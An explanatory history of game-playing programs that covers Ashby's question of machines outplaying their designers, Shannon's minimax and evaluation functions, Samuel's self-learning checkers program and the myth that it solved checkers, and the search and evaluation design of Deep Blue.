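# Game-playing programs that outperformed their own designers, from checkers to Go

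## The question and how a game-playing program works

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as checkers, chess or Go. Programmers have written them since the early 1950s, at first to find out whether a computer could do anything that resembled thinking, and later to study how a machine might learn. Some of these programs came to play better than the people who wrote them, and several now play better than any human.

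W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), addressed the subject in two texts from 1952, both listed in Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of his writings. One is a journal article titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" The other records a talk at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of New York meetings between mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists and social scientists. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, Ashby argued in the talk that chess-playing machines would need random tactics to defeat human opponents.

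Ashby used "outplay" in his title to mean that a program wins by better judgement than its designer's when both look equally far ahead. He set aside the case where a program beats its designer only by looking further ahead. A designer who can calculate three moves ahead may build a machine that calculates six, and the machine may then win without judging positions any better than its designer does.

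As early as 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* allowed that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer" under some circumstances. It was harder to accept that a machine could outplay its designer, because of an old and plausible objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby (1956) took this objection seriously enough to answer it at length in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*.

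Most of the evidence comes from four programs. By 1955, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that could learn. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in 1997. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules and from games against itself. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest.

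### The game tree

Chess, checkers and Go suit a computer because chance plays no part once the players have settled who moves first, and both players can always see the whole position. Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, as a result, in every chess position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. If both players had unlimited intellect, they would therefore draw for colours and survey the pieces, and one of them would resign or offer a draw before the first move.

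In principle a program can work out whether its position is won, drawn or lost. It lists every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on until every line reaches the end of a game. Programmers call the resulting set of branching lines a game tree. A ply is one move by one player, whereas chess players count White's move and Black's reply together as a single move. A two-ply search therefore looks at a move and the reply to it. Once the tree is complete, the program works backwards from the finished games, marking the result of each earlier position until it reaches the one on the board.

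For a small game this is practical. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that each player in ticktacktoe can contemplate all the possibilities and prepare a defence against the other's best moves. A few larger games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation from the number of matches in each pile shows whether the player to move is winning, and engineers had built a machine that played Nim perfectly before Shannon wrote.

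Chess has no known shortcut, and its tree of possible moves is far too big to search completely. Shannon assumed that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs then has 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible continuations. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This is true but a large understatement, since the actual figure is more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

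The exact figure depends on the assumptions and hardly matters. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, assumes 38 legal moves per turn and a game of 84 ply, which gives 38⁸⁴, or more than 10¹³², possible sequences of moves. If each atom in the universe (10⁷⁵ by Ensmenger's figure) had examined a million positions a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered about 10⁹⁹.

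A program can't look up the answer in a table either. Many different orders of moves lead to the same position, so chess has far fewer positions than continuations, but Shannon still estimated about 10⁴³ positions, too many for any table. Checkers has fewer positions and Go has far more. A program of the kind described here could not search any of the three games from the opening move to the end.

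### Scoring a position without finishing the game

A practical program therefore stops after some number of ply and estimates how good the resulting positions are, using a formula or network called the evaluation function. Shannon proposed one for chess, f(P), which scores a position P from White's side. For each feature in the table below, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight, then adds up the results to get f(P). Shannon thought that a full version would need many more terms.

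| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawns | −0.5 |
| Mobility (the number of legal moves available) | 0.1 |

The negative weight penalises weak pawns: doubled (two on one file), backward (left behind by their neighbours) or isolated (with no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). The king's weight of 200 is artificial and only has to exceed everything else combined, so that no gain of material can make up for being checkmated.

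Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and an extra pawn. The material score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. White also has one more isolated pawn than Black, which subtracts 0.5, and five more legal moves, which add 0.5. The total is +1, an advantage of roughly one pawn for White.

All the chess knowledge in this formula comes from people. The values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 were common knowledge among players, and Shannon himself called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. He added that such principles are only statistically valid and that one can probably find a counterexample to any of them. Ashby argued that chess is hard to summarize this way because the value of a position often jumps. A rook moving up a file one square at a time may improve its position slightly with each step, then reach a square where it wins or loses the game. A formula that adds up general features will miss many of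 those jumps.

The program can avoid some of these errors by not stopping its search in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture. An evaluation at that point shows White a queen ahead, although the exchange is even. Shannon concluded that a program should apply the formula only in quiet positions, with no exchange in progress. Samuel built a similar rule into the checkers program, which normally looked at least three ply ahead in the opening and kept going while captures were pending, up to 20 ply.

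### Carrying the scores back

The program now has to choose a move using the scores of the positions at the far end of its search. The usual rule, minimax, is to choose the move whose worst outcome is best, assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. Heading for the highest-scoring position would be a mistake because, as Samuel put it, reaching it "would require the cooperation of the opponent".

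In a two-ply search where White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, the evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions. Positive scores are good for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score carried back |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +2 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +10 | −7 |
| C | +4, +5, −6 | −6 |

Black moves last and wants the score as low as possible. If White plays A, Black will pick the reply that leads to +1, so A is worth +1. By the same reasoning, B is worth −7 and C is worth −6. White plays A because it has the highest value. These three values come from Shannon's diagram; the other six scores are arbitrary.

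Move B has the two highest scores in the table and the best average, +4 against +2 for A. A player hoping the opponent will make a mistake might well try it. Minimax rejects B because a single good reply refutes it.

In symbols, White picks the move i that gives

max over i of [ min over j of f(position after move i and reply j) ].

A deeper search repeats the alternation. At four ply, the program scores only the final positions and works backward. It takes the minimum over Black's second reply, the maximum over White's second move, the minimum over Black's first reply, and finally the maximum over the moves White can play now. The order matters because it reflects the order in which the players choose.

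The number of positions to score grows quickly with search depth. At 30 legal moves per position, two ply give 900 positions, four ply give 810,000 and six ply give 729 million. Shannon used the name "type A" for a program that examines every line to a fixed depth. He also proposed a "type B" program that drops unpromising lines early in order to follow the others further. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are closer to type B and use neural networks in place of a hand-written formula, but like both of Shannon's types, they combine a search of the tree with a way of judging positions.

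A program can gain strength by looking further ahead or by judging positions better, and Ashby's distinction matches this division. A program may beat its designer by using the designer's own evaluation function and searching deeper than the designer can, but it needs a better evaluation function to outplay the designer. Match results alone do not distinguish the two sources of strength, because each can make up for the other. Samuel observed that the quality of the scoring formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. Separating them requires inspecting the program itself, or limiting its search and measuring how much strength it keeps.

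### Measuring strength

Players and programmers usually express playing strength as an Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A single rating tells little, since the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of the points that each player will score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

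expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For d = 200 this gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points, which might mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point rating lead gives 0.91.

The international chess federation (FIDE) uses printed tables that differ slightly from this formula. One table converts a rating difference into a scoring probability, and another does the reverse (FIDE, 2023). ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing an opponent rated 1900. The grandmaster's expected score is exactly 100% under FIDE's system, compared with about 98.7% under the formula, so the grandmaster gains no rating points for a win and loses 5 for a draw.

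Ratings are comparable only among players who have played one another or are linked through shared opponents. A program rated 3500 from games against other programs is not reliably 700 points better than a human rated 2800 from games against humans, unless enough games connect the two groups. A rating also summarises only results, so it cannot show whether a player won by calculation or by judgement.

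### What "exceeding the creator" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different achievements, and each needs its own evidence.

A program may play better than its programmer. A match between the two, or a rating scale that includes both, can settle whether it does. How much the result means depends on how well the programmer plays, since a person who barely knows the game is easy to beat.

A game-playing program is usually called "superhuman" if it is stronger than the best human players under normal match conditions. Showing this requires games against those players. A superhuman program is not necessarily perfect or unbeatable. If it stops its search early and estimates the rest, it can still misjudge a position, even if humans rarely manage to exploit the error.

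Ratings don't measure whether a program has found moves or ideas that nobody knew. Somebody has to compare the program's moves with the record of human play and then judge whether the unfamiliar ones are any good. Novelty alone is easy to produce. One of Shannon's examples of an extremely poor strategy is to number the legal moves and pick one at random, and a program that did this would soon reach positions that no master had ever seen.

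A program could in principle surpass every human just by being fast and consistent, even if a grandmaster would have recognised each of its moves as sound. A program too weak to beat a club player could also find, by chance, a strong opening move that no one had tried.

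## How Samuel's checkers program taught itself to judge positions

Arthur Samuel first planned a checkers program to attract publicity. In the late 1940s he was a professor at the University of Illinois, whose trustees had granted $110,000 for a computer, far too little for the machine he and his colleagues wanted. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), Samuel recalled their plan, which he had come to see as naive. They would build a smaller computer within a few months and use it to beat the winner of a world championship checkers match, due in a neighbouring town the next spring. Then they would ask for more money.

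Nearly two years later Samuel had a program but still no computer to run it on. He moved to IBM, which did not like its engineers to spend company time on checkers, so he did much of the work on his own time. Adding a learning feature made the project look more respectable. The program could also run indefinitely, which made it useful for testing new computers and got him the machine time he needed. The crews testing the IBM 704 let him use the machines from 11 pm to 7 am, and he kept four of them running learning experiments for most of one night.

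Even without learning, the program played a fairly interesting game using minimax search with a weighted scoring formula. In the 1959 paper, Samuel described two ways to make it improve with experience. One stores the results of earlier searches, and the other changes the scoring formula.

### Rote learning

In rote learning, the program stores each position that comes up in play, along with the score its search produced for it. Suppose every search is three ply deep. If a position at the end of a search in a later game matches a stored one, the program uses the stored score instead of the formula. That score came from a three-ply search, so the program is in effect looking six ply ahead along that line. It stores the new result too, and a third game may add another three ply.

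Memory was scarce and searching a long list took time, so Samuel removed duplicates and positions unlikely to be useful, keeping about 53,000. The program recorded every position as if Black were to move, swapping the colours when needed, which nearly halved the number it had to store. If a position contained only kings, the program could also reflect it about the board's diagonals, so that one entry represented up to four positions.

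Several early attempts failed because the program's scores did not favour quick wins over slow ones. Two kings almost always win against one, so once the program had stored all such positions as wins, every move seemed to lead to a win, and it could not pick out the one that made progress. Samuel gave the program what he called a sense of direction by shrinking a score slightly each time the program carried it back one ply. A quick win then scored higher than a slow one, and when the program was losing, it chose the longest defence.

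With rote learning, the program soon imitated master play in the opening. It also learned to avoid most of the obvious traps in the endgame, but its middle game stayed poor, probably because crowded middle-game positions seldom recur, whereas openings repeat from game to game. Rote learning let the program search further ahead, which might help it beat its designer. But because the scoring formula stayed unchanged, rote learning could not help the program outplay him in Ashby's sense.

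### Learning by generalization

Samuel's other method, which he called learning by generalization, adjusts the formula that scores positions. The score is the piece advantage plus 16 other terms, each multiplied by a weight. The program takes the 16 from a list of 38 and keeps the other 22 in reserve.

Of the 38 terms, 27 are simple terms that each compare the two sides on one feature, such as mobility or control of the back row. The other 11 are combinations, which equal 1 when two simple terms stand in a particular relation (both favourable, say) and 0 otherwise. Samuel wanted them because a weighted sum of simple terms cannot express that one feature matters only when another is present. The 27 simple terms form 351 pairs with four combinations each, or 1,404 in all, so he could try only a few at a time.

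Nobody gives the program the correct score of a position, so it compares two of its own estimates. It scores a position with the current formula and saves the result. At its next turn, it searches ahead and scores the line of play that now looks best for both sides. Samuel called the later score minus the earlier one delta. The later score is usually based on more information, because the search has followed moves and captures whose effects the formula could only estimate. If delta is positive, the first estimate was too low and the terms that raised it probably deserve more weight; if delta is negative, they probably deserve less.

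The program does not change the weights directly. For each term it keeps a correlation coefficient C, a running record of how often the sign of the term's contribution has agreed with the sign of delta. After each move it replaces the old value with

C(new) = C(old) − [C(old) − s] / N,

where s is +1 if the two signs agreed this time and −1 if they did not. N stands for the number of times the term has been in use. The program holds N at 16 until a term has had 32 uses, then at 32 until it has had 64, and so on up to a limit of 256, so recent experience always keeps some influence.

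The program then uses the correlations to set the weights. It gives the term with the largest correlation a preset maximum weight. For any other term, it divides the largest correlation by that term's own and rounds down to a whole number n. The term's weight is the maximum divided by 2ⁿ. If a term's correlation turns negative, the program reverses the term's sign.

This example of one complete update uses invented numbers. The formula has only three terms besides the piece advantage, neither side is ahead in pieces, and N and the maximum weight are both 16.

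| Term | Value in the position | C before | Weight before | C after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control | −1 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.625 | 16 |
| Mobility | +5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.172 | 2 |
| Back-row guard | 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |

The saved score is 16 × (−1) + 4 × 5 + 2 × 0 = +4. The later search returns −8, so delta is −12, which means the position was worse than the formula suggested. Centre control contributed a negative amount, matching the sign of delta, so its correlation rises to 0.60 + 0.40/16 = 0.625. Mobility contributed a positive amount, so its correlation falls to 0.25 − 1.25/16, or about 0.172. Back-row guard contributed nothing, so its correlation stays the same.

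Before the update, the correlation for centre control was 2.4 times that for mobility, so n was 2 and mobility had a weight of 16/4 = 4. The ratio is now about 3.6, so n is 3 and the weight is 16/8 = 2. With the new weights, the original position scores −16 + 10 = −6, much closer to the −8 that the search returned. Repeating the search would also change the −8 somewhat, because the search uses the same formula.

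The program also ignores any delta below a minimum size, normally the average of the current weights. It doubles the correction when the piece balance has changed and quadruples it when delta is so large that a win or loss is almost certain.

The program also changed which terms it used. After every move, it recorded a mark against the active term with the lowest correlation. In the first version, a term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. On average, one term left every eight moves and returned to use 176 moves later.

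### Alpha and Beta

Samuel trained the program by having two versions of it play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same formula throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula for the next game, so Alpha then had to improve on the version that had just won.

Samuel began the first series of 28 games with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally. The table gives Alpha's results, the minimum number of times the most heavily weighted term changed, and Samuel's view of the play.

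| Games | Won | Lost | Changes of leading term | Samuel's view of the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | Improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | Fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, but these totals are a poor measure of how well it played. It lost five of the last seven games, when Samuel thought the program was at its best. Its opponent, Beta, had been improving too. As Samuel pointed out, Alpha should win less easily as learning proceeds, and if Beta has a formula that no small change can improve, almost any change to Alpha's formula will make it worse. Evidence of progress has to come from outside their games against each other, and in 1959 it consisted of the opinions of people who had played or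 watched the program, including a verdict that it was a better-than-average player, which Samuel did not attribute to anyone by name.

The learning was also erratic. In the earliest experiments, the program compared a score from the old weights with one from the new, and the weights swung back and forth, much as an electrical circuit oscillates when its feedback is delayed. Samuel fixed this by having the program rescore the earlier position after each change. Newly introduced terms were also a problem. After a single move, a new term's correlation could only be +1 or −1, which was enough to put it at the top of the list. Samuel therefore started each new term as if the program had already used it 16 times and found a correlation of zero.

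Other faults came to light during the first 28 games, and Samuel made four main changes before the second series:

- Bad moves by the opponent had misled the program into thinking well of its own formula. It now made smaller corrections when delta was positive, since a pleasant surprise may only mean that the opponent has blundered.
- New terms had been arriving too often and taking over on thin evidence. The program now replaced one every 32 moves instead of every eight.
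- Credit had been going to positions that allowed a spectacular move, when it belonged to the quieter positions that had prepared the way. If delta was too small to count, the program now kept the older score and compared it with later and later ones until the difference was large enough.
- Beta had been taking over Alpha's formula after a single win, which might be luck. It now waited until Alpha had won a majority of the games.

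In the second series of 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel had chosen the starting terms from the results of the first series, though he did not carry over their weights. The weights now settled instead of fluctuating sharply, though this stability may have slowed learning at the start. The better score does not prove that Alpha played better, because Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often than before, partly by design and partly because a programming error disabled the procedure for some games. Alpha therefore often faced an outdated opponent. Samuel also stopped every unfinished game at 70 moves and judged the result from the position.

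Unlike the rote-learning program, the resulting program played a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. Its openings were unconventional and often poor, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, one of the two corners of a checkerboard where a lone king can shuttle between two squares. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play a better-than-average game in a fairly short time, but he warned that he had not run enough games to show that the learning was completely stable or would reach the best possible weights.

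### What Samuel supplied

Samuel wrote the list of 38 terms. Many were loosely related to concepts that checkers experts use, though he tried and failed to define some of the experts' concepts. He found other terms more or less by accident. One measured how far a side's pieces were spread from the diagonal joining the two double corners, which checkers players don't ordinarily discuss. He had also tried more abstract ways of scoring positions that ignored the usual checkers concepts, but none worked.

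Samuel would have liked the program to invent its own terms, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do this. He refused to give it standard openings or other ready-made advice on play. The program had to work out how much each term mattered and whether it was good or bad for the side that had it. At least 20 different terms ranked first at some time during the first series. Two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed, which suggests that the program was setting the signs itself but was slow to settle on them.

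The piece-advantage term was different because Samuel fixed its sign himself. The formula always favored having more pieces than the opponent, with three ordinary pieces worth as much as two kings. Learning by generalization needs a fixed point of this kind because it only adjusts earlier scores to match later ones. A formula that scored every position as zero would match perfectly but be useless for choosing moves. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at that game. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the program's task.

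### Whether the program played better than Samuel

Samuel claimed in 1959 that a program can learn to play better than its author. Neither the 1959 paper nor its sequel gives the score of any games between him and the program, so the claim rests on his own judgement and on the comments of the amateurs who played it.

The claim that the program outplayed Samuel is easy enough to believe. The sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), describes the programmer, Samuel himself, as "not a very good checker player". If fairly good amateurs found the program tricky, it may well have been too strong for him, though his weakness as a player also makes the claim a modest one.

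It is harder to say whether the program *outplayed* Samuel in Ashby's sense. Samuel could not search thousands of positions in half a minute, and he never reported games in which the program's search was limited to what a person can manage. The best evidence that the program judged positions better than he did is indirect. It arrived at weights that he had not given it and, by his own account, did not know.

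### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who were assembling the first anthology of artificial intelligence research, asked Samuel for an appendix containing the best game his program had played. Samuel responded by challenging Robert Nealey, a strong blind checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program won their game in 1962, and the win became its most famous result.

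IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the later checkers program Chinook, examined both this description and the game in a 1997 book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey was not a former champion at the time, since he first won the state title in 1966, and no recognised master had ever won that event. He had made his name by beating local players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

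According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he advanced the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving up anything in return. Only one other move would have kept the draw. Chinook found a forced win for the program from there by searching only 11 ply. Schaeffer took the blunder as proof that Nealey was not a master, because keeping men on the back row is one of the game's most important principles.

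Samuel's program then gave up its winning position on move 25 by weakening its own back row, which should have allowed Nealey to get a king and draw. Samuel's published notes describe the move as a masterstroke that made victory certain, and Schaeffer seems to have been the first to point out in print that it was a serious mistake. Nealey missed his chance and lost. He later wrote that the computer had played a perfect ending, and that no human had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954. Evidently neither he nor Samuel understood the position well enough to see the mistake.

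Nealey's losing move is harder for a machine to identify as a mistake than Schaeffer's verdict suggests. A programmer who writes the blog brainwagon gave the position to a home-made checkers engine, which searched 18 ply and chose the same move. The programmer blamed a weak evaluation function that gave no credit for guarding the back row. Any good player knows the value of guarding it, and in this game a large amount of search was a poor substitute for that knowledge. At 18 ply the engine also repeated the mistake Samuel's program made on move 25, and it found the right move only at 22 ply.

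### Learning from the masters' games

Nealey played the program again the following year, in six games by mail over more than five months. He won one and drew the other five. The program usually took about a minute per move and Nealey about three. L. W. Taylor, a checkers analyst, picked out the program's six poorest moves, and Samuel had the program try those positions again with different numbers of terms. It had used 15 in the match. With 20 it did no better, but with 10 it chose distinctly better moves in two of the six positions. Samuel suspected that several unimportant terms could together outweigh an important one.

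By the time of the 1967 paper he had changed where the program got its weights. Instead of relying on its own games, it now worked through master games from checkers books, about 250,000 positions in all, and compared the master's move at each point with the alternatives. For every term it counted the alternatives in which the term had a lower value than after the master's move (L) and those in which it had a higher value (H). It then used

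C = (L − H) / (L + H)

as the weight. If mobility is lower than after the master's move in 700 alternatives and higher in 300, its weight is 0.4. In this way the program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute, against about one a minute in actual play. In 1959, by contrast, Samuel had given no special weight to the fact that a book move was presumably the best one.

He also replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which list a separate value for every combination of a small group of terms. Unlike a sum, a table can record that two terms matter only when they occur together. A table for five terms, each of which can be favourable, neutral or unfavourable, needs 3⁵ = 243 entries. The program learned each entry from the masters' moves, and further tables combined the results from several groups.

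Samuel tested both methods by applying the same formula for C to the complete scores, this time counting ties against the program. After training, the weighted sum reached a C of 0.26, which means it ranked about 63% of the alternatives below the master's move. The tables reached 0.48, or about 74%. He estimated that the tables would pick an acceptable move 64% of the time without any search. The program could also look further ahead because of better search methods, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

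The program still lost to the best players. Samuel reported that Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four games they played by mail in 1965, and that the program drew one hurried game over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had beaten recent versions twice. Against Hellman, the program used the older weighted sum, with weights learned from about 150,000 book moves, so those losses do not test what it could learn by playing itself.

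Schaeffer gives a different account, in which Samuel brought the program to the 1966 world championship match between Hellman and the English player Derek Oldbury. IBM sponsored the match on condition that both men play the program. Each played it four times, and it lost all eight games rather easily. In his paper, finished in June 1967, Samuel mentions neither the games with Oldbury nor any with Hellman in 1966, and Schaeffer does not mention the draw. Samuel and Schaeffer may be describing separate events, or one of them may have the date and the details wrong. Either way, the program lost at least four games to the world champion and won none.

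Samuel acknowledged in 1967 that the program still could not outplay checkers masters and that he had made no progress on getting it to invent its own terms for judging positions. People had to choose the terms, so the list was limited by the programmer's poor play and by the experts' inability to put what they knew into words.

Samuel judged his program more harshly in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), his draft of a third paper. He had expected signature tables to prove vastly superior after longer training, but they had not. Even players below master strength had learned to steer the program into positions that it handled very badly. He now credited its improvement more to "brute speed" than to the merit of the learning method, and proposed asking masters to explain why the moves they rejected were bad.

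### How people came to believe that checkers was solved

A game is solved when someone has worked out its result with best play by both sides. Many people concluded from the single win in 1962 that Samuel had solved checkers or come close, though he never claimed either. The mathematician Richard Bellman predicted in 1965 that checkers would be "completely decidable" within ten years. By the late 1970s, writers in popular magazines were reporting that computers had been unbeatable at the game for years. Schaeffer quotes a 1979 book on the brain whose author believed that an improved version of Samuel's program was beating any champion who challenged it.

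Experts also repeated parts of the story. In their obituary *Arthur Samuel*, McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) described Samuel's 1962 opponent as the Connecticut state champion, ranked fourth in the nation. John McCarthy had named the field of artificial intelligence, and Feigenbaum had co-edited the anthology for which Samuel arranged the game.

The belief that Samuel had solved checkers discouraged research on the game for more than 25 years, as programmers turned to chess. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of the Canadian research council why it had turned down his request for money to study artificial intelligence through checkers. The man's answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

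## How Deep Blue combined fast search with grandmasters' knowledge

Early chess programmers mostly tried to imitate how people think about the game. By the late 1970s, the program Chess 4.5 had shown that a fast computer could do better by searching almost every line of play. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, took this further in the 1980s by designing a chip that generated chess moves. In 1988 the machine built around it, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster (a holder of chess's highest title) in a tournament. IBM then hired members of the team, who went on to build Deep Blue.

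Deep Blue used minimax and an evaluation function, as Samuel's program had, but it examined roughly half a million times as many positions a second. People set nearly all the weights in its evaluation function by hand, whereas Samuel's program learned its own.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Like almost every chess program of its time, Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning to search deeper than speed alone would have allowed. This method chooses the same move as minimax without scoring every position.

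In the earlier two-ply example, White's move A was worth +1, and Black's three replies to move B led to +9, −7 and +10. Suppose the program has finished with A and is working through the replies to B. It can stop when it reaches the −7, because Black can hold White to −7 or less after B, which makes B worse than A whatever the third reply leads to. If the program had looked at the −7 reply first, it could have skipped two replies instead of one.

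A deeper search applies the same reasoning at every level. The program tracks alpha, the minimum score White can already guarantee, and beta, the maximum score Black can already hold White to. It stops searching a position as soon as the score there shows that one of the players would have avoided it by choosing a different move earlier. Hsu (1999) pointed out that human players do this without thinking. To reject a move that loses the queen, a player needs to find only one good reply by the opponent.

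The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it always tries the best move first, a search of d ply (where d is even) with b legal moves in each position has to score only

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

positions, instead of b^d. In the two-ply example that means 5 positions instead of 9. Samuel gave figures for checkers, assuming 8 moves per position. Scoring 66,000 positions took his program about five minutes and, with ideal pruning, was enough to look about 10 ply ahead. Without pruning, the same depth would have required 8¹⁰ positions, or about a billion, and more than 1,000 hours. If the program tries the worst moves first, it saves nothing.

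No program can order its moves perfectly, since it would have to know the best move already. Samuel's program did a shallow search first and used the results to sort the moves for a deeper one. Forced captures reduced the real number of choices in checkers to about 6 per position. Pruning without ordering the moves cut this to the equivalent of about 4, and pruning with his best ordering cut it to 2.6.

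The effect is larger in chess because each position has more moves. With Shannon's figure of 30 moves per position, a 12-ply search without pruning would score about 5 × 10¹⁷ positions, which would have taken Deep Blue more than 130 years. With pruning and perfect move ordering, it would score about 1.5 billion, which would have taken about 12 seconds. Deep Blue took about three minutes to reach that depth, partly because its ordering was imperfect and partly because it spent much of its time searching selected lines more deeply.

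### The 1997 machine

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) is the main technical account of the machine. The 1997 version was an IBM computer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips, 480 in all. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. IBM's usual figure for the whole machine was 200 million, but the average during the match was 126 million for searches longer than a minute. Coordinating the chips was difficult because pruning one branch depends on results from another. By the team's rough estimate, the machine ran at 8 to 12% efficiency, so its 480 chips achieved about as much as 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones.

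Deep Blue divided the search by depth. In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four ply, all 30 processors shared the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four, then continued until any exchanges were over. Ordinary software therefore handled less than 1% of the positions, but it controlled the first eight ply, where the programmers could make the search as selective as they liked.

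In three minutes Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 ply, meaning that it examined every line of that length except those it could safely prune. The designers saw this as insurance against simple mistakes. They did not think it would be enough against Kasparov, because strong players calculate much further when the moves are forced. They had learned this when Deep Thought lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine.

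Deep Blue extended its search along forcing lines by giving credit to moves that were much better than all the alternatives, such as the only good answer to a threat. The program counted credit in quarters of a ply and kept a separate total for each side. When a side's total went above 2, the program rounded the excess up to a whole number and searched that many ply deeper. A total of 2.5 added one ply, and 3.25 added two. The other side then had to give up the same amount of credit, which kept the search from growing without limit.

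These extensions took the search to about 40 ply on some lines but reduced its full-width depth by about two ply, which the designers accepted. In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue was a type A program down to about 12 ply and a type B program beyond that. AlphaZero later searched far fewer positions per second and chose them much more selectively.

### Eight thousand features

Deep Blue's evaluation function was a sum, like Shannon's, but with about 8,000 features instead of a handful. Shannon gave a rook 5 points wherever it stood. Deep Blue adjusted the value of a rook according to the column, or file, it was on, using a table with an entry for every combination of these conditions:

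| Condition | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Whether an enemy pawn is on the file | 2 |
| How well the opponent blocks or guards the file | 4 |
| Whether the player's own pawn is on the file | 2 |
| Number of the player's rooks not stuck behind their own pawns | 3 |
| How close the file is to the centre | 4 |

That makes 192 entries for each side. A rook on a file next to the enemy king also counted towards an attack on the king, and the program reduced this bonus as pieces came off the board. Another rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it might soon leave the file by capturing something. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

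Because the features were built into the chips, the machine could check all of them in a fixed time. In ordinary software, each new feature slows the search a little, and the programmer has to decide whether the feature is worth searching less deeply. Deep Blue's designers didn't face that choice, but they couldn't add a feature without making a new chip.

The Deep Blue team revised the machine after it lost to Kasparov in 1996. Before that match, a small version of Deep Blue had lost 2–0 to the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, which convinced the team that he would make an excellent consultant. Many of the new features addressed faults that had shown up in the games against Kasparov or in test games against Benjamin.

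| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions searched per second | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Result against Kasparov | lost 2–4 | won 3½–2½ |

The features still needed weights. Campbell, who did much of this work, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that the team's first weights came "off the top of our head", guided by experience with Deep Thought. Benjamin then came in daily to play the machine and sent Campbell notes on suspicious moves, including moves it had only considered. Campbell had to find out whether the search or the evaluation had caused the problem, or whether the move was good and Benjamin was wrong. He called the process slow and painful.

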